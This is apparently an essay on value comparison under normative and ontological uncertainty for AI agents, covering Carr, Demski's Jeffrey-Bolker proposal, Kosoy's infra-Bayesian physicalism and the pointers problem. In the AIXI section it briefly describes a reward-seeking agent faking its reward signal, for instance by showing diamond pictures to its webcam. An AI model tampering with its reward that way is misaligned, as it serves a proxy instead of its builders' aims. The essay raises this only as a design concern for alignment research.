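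Expected utility needs a common scale only if the sizes of the differences in value also matter. They don't matter to someone who follows My Favourite Theory or the Caprice rule, and they can't matter if a theory only ranks outcomes, because it then has no differences to measure. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of a theory on which donating \$5,000 to a malaria charity is better than donating \$4,999, and both are better than bombing a school. If the theory is merely ordinal, it doesn't imply that the bombing is *much* worse, and the paper suggests that this may make it irrational to give such a theory any credence. That is a good reason to doubt that many moral theories are merely ordinal, but a goal that somebody has hastily rewritten for a new physics could easily be.

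The agent needs no rule for setting a scale if the theories already share a unit or a fixed point, even when they disagree and the sizes count. The agent that wanted water could compare lake and ice in litres because both hypotheses were about the same lake. By contrast, the same paper describes one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only the cultivation of virtues does. Neither theory includes a way to convert between the two, so averaging their values would be like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

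The philosopher Jacob Ross proposed using fixed points to compare theories. His method takes two outcomes whose difference in value is assumed to be the same under both theories, and rescales one theory until the two differences match. Suppose the diamond maker has a one-gram diamond in a drawer, which is better than an empty drawer by 2 units under $U_0$ and by 5 units under $U_1$. If the agent treats this difference as equal under both theories, it must multiply $U_1$ by 0.4. Machine A's expected advantage is then $0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.44$, so the agent should run it.

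The agent needs a reason to hold that particular difference constant. One is that the diamond in the drawer is the same object whichever physics is right. Riedener offers another kind of reason, that we should prefer the comparisons that fit best with our other beliefs and require the least change in them. Someone who has always valued the drawer's contents would need an explanation for suddenly valuing them two and a half times as much after learning something about particles.

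But suppose the agent also owns a diamond-coated saw blade, which is 2 units better than nothing by $U_0$ and 1 unit better by $U_1$. If it holds the blade's value constant, it must multiply $U_1$ by 2, which favors machine B. The diamond and the blade can't both be the right fixed point, because $U_0$ rates them equally and $U_1$ doesn't. A fixed point therefore removes the need for a further rule only if every other fixed point the agent finds equally compelling gives the same scale, or at least the same choice. This is also why the mass of slow objects worked as a fixed point for Newton's "mass" while no single sample did for "heat".

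Sepielli once proposed a weaker basis for comparison. If two theories agree that the difference between $x$ and $y$ is, say, three times the difference between $y$ and $z$, we may treat the difference between $x$ and $y$ as the same size in both theories. Agreement on ratios is not enough, because two people can agree on them and still differ in how much they care, as in the holiday cities example.

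When the theories provide no unit and no convincing fixed point, the agent can choose a scale by *normalization*, applying the same rule to every theory. Ted Lockhart proposed setting the best available action to 1 and the worst to 0 on each theory, separately for each decision. With two actions and two theories that disagree, this rule always favors the action preferred by the more probable theory, however little is at stake under it. Adding a third action can also reverse the choice between the first two. Suppose $O_0$ has probability 0.6 and $O_1$ has probability 0.4. Machine A has utility 1 under $O_0$ and 0 under $O_1$, and machine B has 0 and 1. Lockhart's rule leaves these values unchanged, so A has expected utility 0.6 and B has 0.4. Now add a machine D with utility −1 under $O_0$ and 0 under $O_1$. Under $O_0$, the rule keeps A at 1 but raises B to 0.5. B's expected utility becomes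 $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$, so the agent should now run B instead of A, even though it would never run D.

Another rule, variance normalization, rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance, a standard measure of spread, over a chosen set of options.

Some philosophers hope to do without normalization. MacAskill has suggested that amounts of value may be like electric charges, which have definite sizes whatever units we use. If so, there would be a fact about how the theories compare. Carr proposes averaging over what an action's real value might be, without comparing theories. The disagreement matters in practice because estimates of how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a human's can depend on what the estimators hold constant.

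An agent that leaves the two functions as the programmers wrote them is still choosing a scale. If it adds $0.6\,U_0$ and $0.4\,U_1$, the scale depends on which outcomes the programmers happened to assign utilities of 0 and 1.

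## Uncertainty about value without comparing theories

The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr thinks an agent can calculate expected value without first putting rival theories on a common scale. In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), she suggests that the agent ask how good an act really is and divide its credence among the possible answers, instead of asking how good the act is on each theory. Carr writes about people who don't know what morality requires of them, but an agent unsure of its own goal could try the same thing.

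### One function under a description

Carr assumes that one utility function is in fact correct. The agent doesn't know which, but it can still refer to the function de dicto, and Carr writes the function specified in this way as $\mathbf{u}$. Her later paper, *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, gives the expected value of an act $a$ as

$$E(a) = \sum_{\lambda} cr\big(\mathbf{u}(a) = \lambda\big)\cdot\lambda$$

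where $\lambda$ runs over the values the act might have, and $cr(\mathbf{u}(a) = \lambda)$ is the agent's credence that its real value is $\lambda$. The agent should choose an act with the highest expected value.

Suppose someone thinks that keeping a certain promise is equally likely to have a value of 4 or a value of 1. Its expected value is 2.5, whether she got those values from one theory, several, or none. Many people have no theory of lying but think that a lie they told was probably a small wrong and possibly a serious one.

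The buyer choosing between the Porsche and the Ferrari had a separate utility function $U_v$ for each claim about what matters, and nothing fixed the scale of one relative to another. Carr's formula has only one utility function.

### Two outcomes with stipulated values

The values $\lambda$ still need a zero and a unit. Carr's device is to pick two outcomes that the agent knows to differ in value and stipulate a number for each, much as Celsius thermometers use the freezing and boiling points of water. If the worse outcome $x$ gets 0 and the better outcome $y$ gets 1, the value of any act is

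$$V(a) = \frac{\mathbf{u}(a) - \mathbf{u}(x)}{\mathbf{u}(y) - \mathbf{u}(x)}$$

Multiplying $\mathbf{u}$ by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change $V(a)$. The factor $k$, which determined whether the diamond maker should run machine A or machine B, no longer appears.

One objection is that this only relabels the comparison between theories, since an agent that thinks an act is worth either 4 or 1 has compared its value on one hypothesis with its value on another. Carr replies that the agent is comparing possible values of a single quantity, not the outputs of two functions. She compares this to a change in one person's taste for coffee. Economists who think nobody can compare two people's utilities needn't object when a woman says she might like coffee a lot next year or might not like it much.

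The later paper adds that the agent stipulates how its hypotheses about value relate to each other and doesn't have to discover it. This stipulation determines which possibilities the agent is talking about. The hypotheses "this act is okay, though nothing to applaud" and "this act is downright monstrous" get their meaning from their contrast with each other, and nobody has to extract them from complete theories.

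The analogy is convincing partly because so little changes. The woman presumably likes tea, sleep and her friends about as much as before, so she can compare coffee with them. If all her tastes might change together, it would be much less clear what "a lot" meant.

### The same doubt measured two ways

Carr treats the choice of the two outcomes as arbitrary. We can test this with an example of our own. An agent gives credence 0.5 to each of two hypotheses about value, $H_1$ and $H_2$. It sets its scale with a pair of outcomes, which we call the first yardstick. On this scale, act $a$ is better than act $b$ by 2 units if $H_1$ is true, and worse by 1 unit if $H_2$ is true. The agent should choose $a$, since its expected advantage is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

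Suppose another pair of outcomes differs in value by 4 of these units on $H_1$ and by 1 on $H_2$. If the agent uses this pair's difference as its unit instead, it must divide every difference on $H_1$ by 4 and leave those on $H_2$ unchanged.

| | Advantage of $a$ on $H_1$ | Advantage of $a$ on $H_2$ | Expected advantage of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First yardstick | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Second yardstick | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |

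The agent should now choose $b$, though its credences in $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the same as before, and so is everything each hypothesis implies about how the acts and outcomes compare. As with the factor $k$, there is a threshold, and any yardstick that counts for more than twice as much on $H_1$ as on $H_2$ favors $b$. Choosing Celsius is harmless because the choice of temperature scale doesn't usually change the relative sizes of the temperature differences we average. Here the choice of yardstick does change the relative sizes of the differences being averaged, because the agent is unsure how the two yardsticks compare.

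The agent could keep choosing $a$ under the second yardstick by raising its credence in $H_1$ to 0.8, which gives $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. But picking a new yardstick isn't evidence for $H_1$.

Hedden published a similar argument against Sepielli's method of scaling theories by the ratios on which they agree. He compares Totalism, on which the value of a world is its total happiness, with Averagism, on which it is the average. On both views, one person at happiness 10 is better than one person at 4, and this gap is three times the gap between one person at 4 and one at 2. The same holds for the corresponding worlds with two people. If we match the theories on the one-person worlds, Totalism gives the two-person worlds values of 20, 8 and 4, while Averagism gives them 10, 4 and 2. If we match them on the two-person worlds instead, their values for the one-person worlds differ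 by a factor of 2. Hedden notes that Gustafsson and Torpman sketched the same problem independently.

Hedden's factor of 2 can change what an agent should do. Suppose an agent has equal credence in Totalism and Averagism and must choose between a world with one person at 10 and a world with two people at 7. With the one-person yardstick, the larger world is better by 4 on Totalism and worse by 3 on Averagism, so the agent should choose it. With the two-person yardstick, the gain on Totalism shrinks to 2 while the loss on Averagism is still 3, so the agent should choose the one-person world.

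The effect grows with population size. Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If we compare total and average happiness directly, which amounts to assuming that the two theories agree on how much a change matters when only one person exists, he calculates that an agent should adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident of Averagism. If we instead assume that they agree on how much a change in the happiness of all 6 billion existing people matters, the threshold falls to two thirds.

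Sepielli's method leads to contradiction in such cases because it requires the theories to match on both sets of worlds. Carr's device is consistent because the agent stipulates only one pair and treats the value of everything else as uncertain. But two agents with the same evidence can follow her rule, pick different pairs and act differently.

Carr could say that the example misdescribes her agent, who simply has credences about how much better $a$ is than $b$ and doesn't start from $H_1$ and $H_2$ and then convert them. That answers the charge of arbitrariness only if the agent has some reason to have those credences rather than the ones it would have with the other yardstick.

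### Where the shared unit comes from

In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, a reply to Carr, Aboodi (2022) agrees that comparison is no problem once an agent has rationally divided its credence among functions that share a unit. His main question is how an agent could justifiably come to divide its credence this way, and he notes that Carr gives no example of one that does.

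Aboodi describes a man, Extani*, who is unsure whether he may eat fish because he doesn't know whether to side with the philosopher W. D. Ross or with Peter Singer. Extani* has found a blog in which Singer recommends maximizing the expected value of a function $F_1$, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends the same for a function $F_2$. He isn't thinking about Ross's or Singer's theories, but he still can't justify simply averaging the two functions, because he has no reason to think that their units are the same. He needs what Aboodi calls an "exchange rate".

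According to Aboodi, the problem arises when an agent's initial hypotheses don't all refer to the same unit. This is typical when the doubt comes from trusting experts or from disagreement between peers. But someone whose own intuitions conflict may be able to build all the hypotheses herself, using the same unit for each.

His example is a woman called Inti, who is deciding whether to eat a fish. Animal suffering seems negligible to her next to human concerns, but she suspects that this intuition is a prejudice. She first assumes that the intuition is sound and gives eating the fish a value of 1, a neutral act 0, and avoiding the fish −1, because avoiding it would be frustrating. Then she assumes that the intuition is mistaken. She is confident that the frustration is just as bad either way, so avoiding the fish is still −1, but eating it is now −6. With equal credences, eating has an expected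 value of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-6) = -2.5$ and avoiding has −1, so she asks her companion to take the fish away.

Her conclusion depends heavily on holding the frustration constant across the two assumptions. If values under the second assumption counted for less than two fifths as much, eating would be the better choice, because its advantage of 2 under the first assumption would outweigh its disadvantage of 5 under the second. But Inti has a reason to hold the frustration constant, since finding out that fish matter more wouldn't change how badly she wants lunch.

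Aboodi adds a variant, Inti*, who thinks of each of her two functions as a moral theory and whose comparisons are as well justified as Inti's. So Carr's method may work only where comparing theories openly would have worked too, and Aboodi thinks this threatens some of its significance. He doesn't claim to have shown that the two approaches always work in the same cases, but nothing in Carr's method seems to let one work without the other.

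The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a good yardstick. Someone is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does too. She would naturally give a unit of welfare the same value either way. Any two outcomes that differ only in welfare then set the same scale, so it doesn't matter which pair she uses. In Hedden's example, the two views agree on several sets of worlds, but those sets give different scales.

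The encyclopedia groups Carr with philosophers who believe in a universal scale of value, and it raises the question of whether two theories could be rivals if they ranked all acts and outcomes alike and differed only in how much everything mattered. Carr's device avoids this question, because once the numbers for two outcomes are stipulated, such theories assign the same number to every act. The device also leaves the agent unable to express the thought that everything would matter less to it if the new theory were true. That thought describes the agent in the previous section, which was nearly convinced of the new physics but cared little about what happened in it.

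### Keeping more than one scale

An agent with no reason to prefer either yardstick could use both. Carr's later paper treats cases where each theory is precise but the relation between the theories isn't. The agent keeps a set of scales and applies a rule such as Caprice, which permits both $a$ and $b$ in the two-yardstick example.

She also extends the de dicto formula to cases where the correct values are themselves indeterminate. The agent then divides its credence among lists of functions, and calculates one expected value for each position in the list:

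$$E_i(a) = \sum_{U} cr(\mathbf{U} = U)\cdot u_i(a)$$

Here $U = \langle u_1, \dots, u_n \rangle$ is a list that might be the right one, and $\mathbf{U}$ is the right list, whichever it is.

The agent with the box of helium may doubt its physics as well as its goal. Adding a microgram of dust increases the mass by 1 microgram in Newton's physics and on both readings of "mass" in Einstein's. Heating the gas adds 3 micrograms in Einstein's physics if "mass" means relativistic mass, and otherwise adds nothing. If the agent's credence in Einstein's physics is $p$, heating has an expected value of $3p$ on the relativistic reading and 0 on the rest-mass reading. As long as $p$ is below one third, the dust is better on both readings, and the agent can choose it without settling what "mass" meant. Above one third, heating is better on the relativistic reading and the dust is better on the rest-mass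 reading. This calculation uses slow objects to give the two theories a common unit.

When both theories leave the values indeterminate, it matters how the agent pairs a reading under one theory with a reading under the other. Carr gives an example with two equally probable theories, each with two readings. Under one pairing, option A has expected values of 4.5 and 0 and option B has 1 and 2, so each option is best once. Under the other, A has 2.5 and 2 and B has 1.5 both times, so B is no longer permissible. Including every possible pairing isn't always right, because two theories may agree about part of what makes an act good, and then a reading of one should go with the same reading of the other. Carr's agent specifies its hypotheses about the acts in relation to each other from the start, rather than looking for the correct pairing.

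### What an outcome's real value would be

The diamond maker could use Carr's rule if the phrase "the value this outcome really has for me" referred to something. For Carr's moral agent, the moral truth can determine that value, if there is such a truth, but only the agent itself and its surroundings can determine what is correct about a goal.

If "diamond" refers to the same stuff in both ontologies, the phrase could pick out a number of grams, but then the agent's unit comes from that stuff, not from Carr's device. If the goal is indeterminate, the phrase picks out no single value.

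Another candidate is the strength of the agent's own desire. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, argues that a morally uncertain person shouldn't take values from the theories at all. She should ask how much she would desire each option, supposing a theory were true. If $d(A \mid T_j)$ is that strength of desire and $P(T_j)$ is her credence in the theory, the value to maximize is

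$$ED(A) = \sum_j d(A \mid T_j)\,P(T_j)$$

He describes a lottery winner who is unsure whether to give money to a malaria charity or to her family. On an impartial theory, in which she has credence 0.4, the charity is worth 1,000 and the family 10. On a theory that puts family first, in which she has credence 0.6, the charity is worth 40 and the family 60. If she takes these values at face value, the charity has an expected value of 424 and the family 40. But she may find that, even supposing the impartial theory is true, she would want to help the charity only moderately. If the strength of that desire were 30 instead of 1,000, the charity's expected value would fall to 36, below the family's 40.

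Makins says this avoids the problem of scale because it uses a single function, which measures something psychological. Richard Bradley, who wrote the classification of uncertainty with Drechsler, objects that a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things, so we can compare two options on one supposition but not options on different suppositions. Makins replies that we make such comparisons all the time. We may find the beach desirable if it is sunny and not if it is rainy. We can also ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive skin test.

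Neither example seems to settle the matter. Probabilities have the same limits on any supposition, certainty that something is false and certainty that it is true, but strength of desire has no such limits. Someone who prefers a sunny beach to a rainy one compares the two from a single standpoint, because the weather hasn't changed what she wants. The diamond maker doesn't know whether a change of ontology is like a change in the weather or like a change of standpoint.

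Even if such comparisons make sense, the agent may not have the desires that the formula needs. A person can perhaps tell how much she would care about her family if an impartial theory were true. But the diamond maker is in the position of Extani*, because its programmers wrote its two functions, $U_0$ and $U_1$, separately. Unless they also gave it a way to trade one off against the other, it has no further desires it could consult.

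### Yardsticks that two ontologies share

Carr's device requires less than a full translation map, because the agent needs to identify only two outcomes in both ontologies and every other value follows from those. But de Blanc's corridor shows that even this can go wrong.

Suppose the agent that wanted to be as far as possible from the left wall, and had to choose between two trolleys, values every step within a corridor equally. It could set its scale by the difference in value between the two ends, or by the difference between the left end and the cell next to it. With the first scale it would choose the trolley for the short corridor, and with the second it would choose the other one. Both pairs of outcomes exist in both ontologies, and the agent knows that the outcomes in each pair differ in value.

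If the two ontologies have no states in common, the agent has no ready-made pair. It could use its acts instead, since Carr's formula applies to acts directly and the agent has the same body and can press the same buttons whichever physics is right. But the value of pressing a button depends on what happens next, which the two ontologies describe differently. So the agent can treat the difference in value between two acts as constant only if it already thinks their results matter equally in both ontologies.

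The agent could also look for outcomes that it can describe without using the terms of either ontology, such as the drawer being full or empty, or what its own sensors record. It could then identify these outcomes whichever physics was right, but it would still need a reason to care about each one as much under one physics as under the other. It would have such a reason if it wanted a full drawer, or a certain sensor reading, for its own sake.

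## Goals defined on something every world model shares

An agent that wanted a certain sensor reading for its own sake could be unsure about physics without being unsure about its goal, because the sensor would give readings under every theory it considered and it would want the same ones. Several writers have looked for something like this that every world model contains. If an agent's utility function covers only that shared thing, the agent can use the same function in every ontology and needs no normalization.

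### Sensory input

De Blanc points out that the possible percept sequences, meaning the streams of sensory input the agent might receive, stay the same when its ontology changes. Hutter's AIXI takes advantage of this. Part of its input is a reward signal, which is just a number, and it acts to make the total as large as possible. If $h$ is a hypothesis, $x$ a stream of input and $R(x)$ the total reward in that stream, then

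$$EU(A) = \sum_h P(h) \sum_x P_A(x \mid h)\,R(x) = \sum_x P_A(x)\,R(x)$$

$R$ is the same under every hypothesis $h$, so changing its unit can't affect the choice. The diamond maker, by contrast, had $U_0$ for one ontology and $U_1$ for the other. The hypotheses don't appear in the last expression, and they affect AIXI's choice only because they predict different input.

The drawback is that the agent wants the signal, so it has a reason to fake it, like the agent that shows pictures of diamonds to its own webcam. De Blanc objects that an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and that any reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. He would rather put the real aim into the utility function than leave it in an external system that the agent may try to manipulate.

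Defining goals on sensor readings does little harm for a goal like Oscar1's drink, but for the person with the gold ring, a perfect imitation would be a failure that no sensor reading would reveal.

Goals defined on percepts also carry over to a new theory more easily than to new sensors. De Blanc leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors. A utility function over webcam streams no longer applies once a spectrometer replaces the webcam. The new equipment could still deliver a reward number, but someone would have to decide what to reward.

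Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, thinks that agents of this kind also end up with strange beliefs. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she explained to Filan that the laws of physics don't specify what a particular camera will record, so an agent whose hypotheses are about its own input needs extra "bridge rules" that connect particles to pixels. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. The agent may consider the hypothesis that a fundamental constant of nature changes whenever this happens. A physicist would dismiss this, because physics gives that camera no special role. But "all pixels are black" is a very simple event in the agent's own terms, so the hypothesis is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, and an agent that favors simple hypotheses has to take it seriously.

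### Propositions with no basic level

Abram Demski proposes attaching value to propositions instead. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020), he argues against a view he calls *reductive utility*, in which a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and an agent's preferences are a computable function from such worlds to numbers. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. If physicists later adopt a theory without quarks, the detector has no input.

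Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In the *Jeffrey-Bolker framework*, an agent has beliefs and preferences about *events*, which are propositions such as "there is a diamond in the drawer". The agent can join events with "and" and "or" and can negate them, but events needn't be sets of worlds. A world would be an event that described everything, and there may be no such event, because it may always be possible to add detail. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience.

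On the reductive view, we start with the utilities of worlds and average them to get the value of an event. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, the agent values events directly, and the values only have to fit together. If $V(E)$ is the value, or *desirability*, of event $E$, and $F$ is any other event, then

$$V(E) = P(F \mid E)\,V(E \wedge F) + P(\neg F \mid E)\,V(E \wedge \neg F)$$

whenever both parts have nonzero probability. The equation holds on the reductive view as well, but there the values of worlds explain the values of events. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

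His example is a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever pushes it and −10 if it never does. A program that evaluates whole worlds would have to search an endless history for the push, and it would never finish if there wasn't one. An agent that evaluates events needs only the probability that it will ever push the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 that it never will, and divides the remaining 3/4 among the days, halving the amount each day. The expected value is 5 at the start, 2 after one day without a push, and about −1.4 after two.

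Kosoy doubts that this works as generally as Demski suggests. In a review of his essay, she imagines that someone picks a program at random and that the button goes down on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. The agent can compute the probability for any particular day. But the probability that the button ever goes down is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute.

### Whether events settle the scale

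We can apply the framework to the diamond maker. Let $D$ be the event that its vault gains a gram of diamond. Suppose that $V(D)$ is 10 and that gaining nothing is worth 0. Suppose also that the agent's credence is 0.6 in $O_0$ and 0.4 in $O_1$, both given $D$ and given not-$D$. Machine A adds a gram only if $O_0$ is right, and machine B adds one only if $O_1$ is right. When the agent first hears of $O_1$, it has to divide the old event $D$ in two.

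| $V(D \wedge O_0)$ | $V(D \wedge O_1)$ | $V(D)$ | Value of running A | Value of running B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Both rows satisfy the equation but favor different machines. Because the agent has one function $V$ with one unit, it doesn't have to convert between two scales. But it still needs an opinion about how much a gram matters under each physics, and its old opinion about $D$ determines only the average.

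The first row describes an agent that cares about diamond, whatever diamond consists of. If the agent always had this attitude, its uncertainty is factual, and the values of 10 and 10 follow from the attitude. But the axioms don't require the attitude. The agent also needs a probability that a given arrangement of particles in $O_1$ makes $D$ true, which raises the question about carbon-14 again.

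Kosoy agrees with Demski that the ontology problem is real, but says that the framework offers "some hint of a solution at best". 

She says that to complete it, someone would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how the agent revises their desirability as it learns. Demski hopes to do this with logical induction, a method for assigning gradually improving probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved. Kosoy thinks he hasn't shown that logical induction can do this.

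Attaching desirability to events doesn't by itself remove the basic level either. In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) treat events as sets of complete states, which include the consequences of the agent's act. They show that if an agent's ranking of events satisfies certain axioms, a probability and an ordinary utility function on the states can represent it, with each event ranked by its conditional expected utility. An agent could therefore rank events exactly as Demski describes and still have a utility function on worlds that represents the ranking.

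The framework also includes a theory of choice. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, says that Bolker's theorem can underwrite evidential decision theory, on which an act is as good as the news that one has done it. Suppose the diamond maker's owners usually run machine A only when the vault is already full. The diamond maker would then count it as good news that it is about to run A, even if A makes nothing. Causal decision theorists think an agent should ask what its act would bring about, and Joyce sets out to give them a comparable theorem. An agent could adopt Jeffrey's account of value without his account of choice, but it would need more than the desirabilities of events.

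### Economists and hippies

Kosoy thinks an agent can have an ordinary utility function without reducing everything to physics. In the discussion under Demski's essay, she suggests defining the function on whatever everyday ontology the agent starts with. That ontology leaves most details open, and physics comes in as the agent learns a more detailed model of how everyday objects behave. If she cares about people, she says, her utility function comes with a model of what a person is, with many adjustable parameters and perhaps a fuzzy boundary.

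Demski replies that people don't stick to one everyday ontology. He describes two, both of which carry values. In the ontology of classical economics, only individuals have utility, each values only their own pleasure, and the market implicitly sets the exchange rate between different people's utilities. In what he calls the hippie ontology, people and things have good or bad energy, and people can be on the same wavelength. Someone might see merit in both and want to combine what they value.

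An agent can't combine its values from the two ontologies by giving each ontology a probability and averaging, because they aren't rival accounts of the same things. Demski says the combination might be closer to an intersection, since the ontologies mostly describe different entities, but he doesn't think that is right either. Deciding how the values fit together takes philosophical work. He suspects this work may never finish, which is one reason he doesn't want to require that preferences be a function of some fixed set of entities.

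Kosoy asks why we should want to reconcile them. She distinguishes the preferences an ideal agent could have from those humans have. Humans are only partly coherent, and she sees no reason a mathematical theory of rationality should tell them how to merge economics with good vibrations. She would model a person's preferences as changing over time, and an AI would have to learn by observation how they change.

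She seems right that no axiom will do the merging. But Demski's example shows a kind of doubt that a probability over ontologies doesn't capture. A party can make its guests better off and have bad energy. Someone who accepts both descriptions has to decide how much pleasure is worth how much good energy, even when they are certain of all the facts. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework can represent their decision, since "the guests are better off and the energy is bad" is an event like any other, but it doesn't help them make it.

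### Computations

Kosoy's own proposal, developed with Alexander Appel, is *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. "Infra-Bayesian" means that when the agent can't settle on one probability distribution, it keeps a set of them and judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. "Physicalism" means that the agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, without giving the agent a special position in it.

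Each hypothesis has its own set of possible physical states, but every hypothesis also covers the outputs of computer programs. These outputs are the same whether the world consists of atoms or quarks. The agent may be unsure of an output, just as most of us are unsure of the trillionth digit of pi, and a hypothesis can link this uncertainty to physics. For example, if a computer is calculating the digit, the number on its screen will match the program's output.

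The agent can then ask which programs a universe is running. Kosoy's test, as she put it to Filan, is whether the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Take a program that outputs 0 or 1. Let $\phi_0(x)$ be the probability of physical state $x$ if the output is 0, and $\phi_1(x)$ its probability if the output is 1. Then

$$P(\text{the universe runs the program}) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|\phi_0(x) - \phi_1(x)\big|$$

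Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. The right-hand side is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7$, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7. If the lamp were equally likely to be lit in both cases, the bound would be 0. The right-hand side is only a lower bound because the program might be running in some detail of the universe that the hypothesis left out.

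The agent's goal is a loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed, so that smaller is better. The loss $L(y, \alpha)$ depends on the programs' outputs, $y$, and on what the physical universe reveals about those outputs, $\alpha$. If the agent gives hypothesis $i$ the probability $\zeta_i$, and $B_i(\pi)$ is the set of distributions over $(y, \alpha)$ that the hypothesis allows when the agent follows policy $\pi$, then the loss to minimize is, roughly,

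$$\sum_i \zeta_i \max_{\theta \in B_i(\pi)} E_\theta\big[L(y, \alpha)\big]$$

$L$ has no subscript $i$ because it is the same for every hypothesis. The physical states differ from one hypothesis to the next, but the agent discards them once it has worked out which programs are running, so it never has to compare a state made of atoms with a state made of quarks.

To apply this to diamond, the designers choose a physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as the atomic model, and write it as a program that calculates how a collection of atoms changes over time. For each hypothesis, the agent asks whether the universe runs this program along a history that contains diamond. A universe of quarks may do so, if the behavior of its quarks depends on the program's outputs as the lamp did. The old ontology can therefore be a false account of what exists, as long as the universe carries out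 that ontology's calculations.

### What a goal about computations leaves out

The designers still have to choose the physics. Kosoy and Appel observe that one could define diamond by its large-scale properties or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics, and that the two definitions might pick out the same things in our universe but different things in others, as on Twin Earth. They think there is no single right choice. The agent's later uncertainty is factual because the designers have already settled what the goal is, and if the original instruction was indeterminate, they settled it by decision.

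An old physical theory is usually wrong as well as incomplete. Incompleteness isn't much of a problem, since the program can leave some outcomes unspecified. But suppose the atomic model implies that no atom ever turns into a different element. A universe in which carbon-14 decays into nitrogen doesn't run that program exactly, only something close to it, so the agent would need a further rule for how close the match has to be.

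Kosoy told Filan that it also doesn't matter whether the universe runs a program with a certain input once or 80 times, and that the number of runs isn't even well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear how many copies there are when one computer performs every step twice to guard against errors, or has thicker wires. This worry about counting is reasonable, but someone who wants there to be many happy people may be unwilling to count two lives that are exactly alike as one.

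The largest drawback is what Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*. Because the test can show that a program is running but never that one isn't, the loss can't be allowed to rise when the universe runs more programs. Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, being in a green room and being in a red room. Having both must be at least as good as having only one, and having neither must be the worst outcome. The theory therefore excludes the preference of an agent that hates the red room and wants only the green one.

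On this theory no world can be worse than no world at all, so an agent that follows it could never prefer nothing to a universe full of pain. Kosoy and Appel call this odd and list several possible responses: humans, who seem to have such preferences, may not be perfect physicalists; something may be wrong with the formalism; or perhaps we should accept the result. In her review of Demski's essay, Kosoy calls this principle her theory's main caveat, but says the theory at least shows that the ontology problem can be solved without giving up utility functions.

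The theory may also make it partly subjective which programs are running. If an agent is certain of a program's output, it can't compare the world in which the output is 0 with the world in which it is 1, and the theory then counts the program as running in every universe, as it does for $2 + 2$. Two agents who agreed about every particle but knew different amounts of mathematics could therefore disagree about what the universe computes. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the disagreement might disappear once we treat the agents' knowledge as part of the physical world, but they leave this for later work.

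### Variables that exist only in a model

John Wentworth, who proved the natural latents theorem with Lorell, raises a difficulty for all of these proposals, which he calls the *pointers problem*. People's values depend mostly on things they infer, such as trees, other people and happiness, and not on the raw light and sound that reach them. These things are hidden variables in a person's model of the world. Yet people also want the real thing, so they want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. The problem is to say what the hidden variables correspond to in the world, or in a better model. Sometimes they correspond to nothing. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy the wish.

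A goal about percepts seems to avoid the problem, because in any one model it can exactly imitate a goal about hidden variables. If $u(X)$ is the utility of the hidden variables $X$, $o$ is what the agent observes and $a$ is what it does, we can define

$$u'(o, a) = E\big[u(X) \mid o, a\big]$$

Wentworth points out that an agent that maximizes $u'$ makes the same choices as one that maximizes $u$, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. But the expectation in $u'$ comes from a particular model, and when that model changes, the two agents choose differently.

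Suppose a 10-gram stone passes a laboratory test, and under the old model a stone that passes has a 95% chance of being diamond. The stone then has an expected 9.5 grams of diamond, and both agents prefer it to a certain 7 grams. A better theory then reveals that a common lookalike also passes, which cuts the chance to 50%. The agent that cares about diamond revises its estimate to 5 grams and takes the certain 7 grams. The agent with the fixed function $u'$ still values a passed test at 9.5 grams and takes the stone, because the old model's mistakes are built into its goal.

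Goals about events do better here, because the agent can revise the probability that the stone is diamond, but they do worse when the valued thing turns out not to exist. Demski imagines a belief system that justifies almost everything as a way of making one's ancestors happy, which depends on the ancestors still existing. If a believer becomes certain that they don't, "the ancestors are happy" has probability zero, and the Jeffrey-Bolker framework leaves the desirability of such an event undefined. The believer can then coherently keep valuing family feasts, for example, for their own sake or become indifferent to them.

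A goal about computations needs a program for whatever the agent values. Kosoy and Appel suggest that for humans this program might come from a "theory of people" implicit in our brains. If the theory is badly wrong, it may describe a program that no universe runs. Every policy would then have the same loss, which by the monotonicity principle is the worst possible, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy over another.

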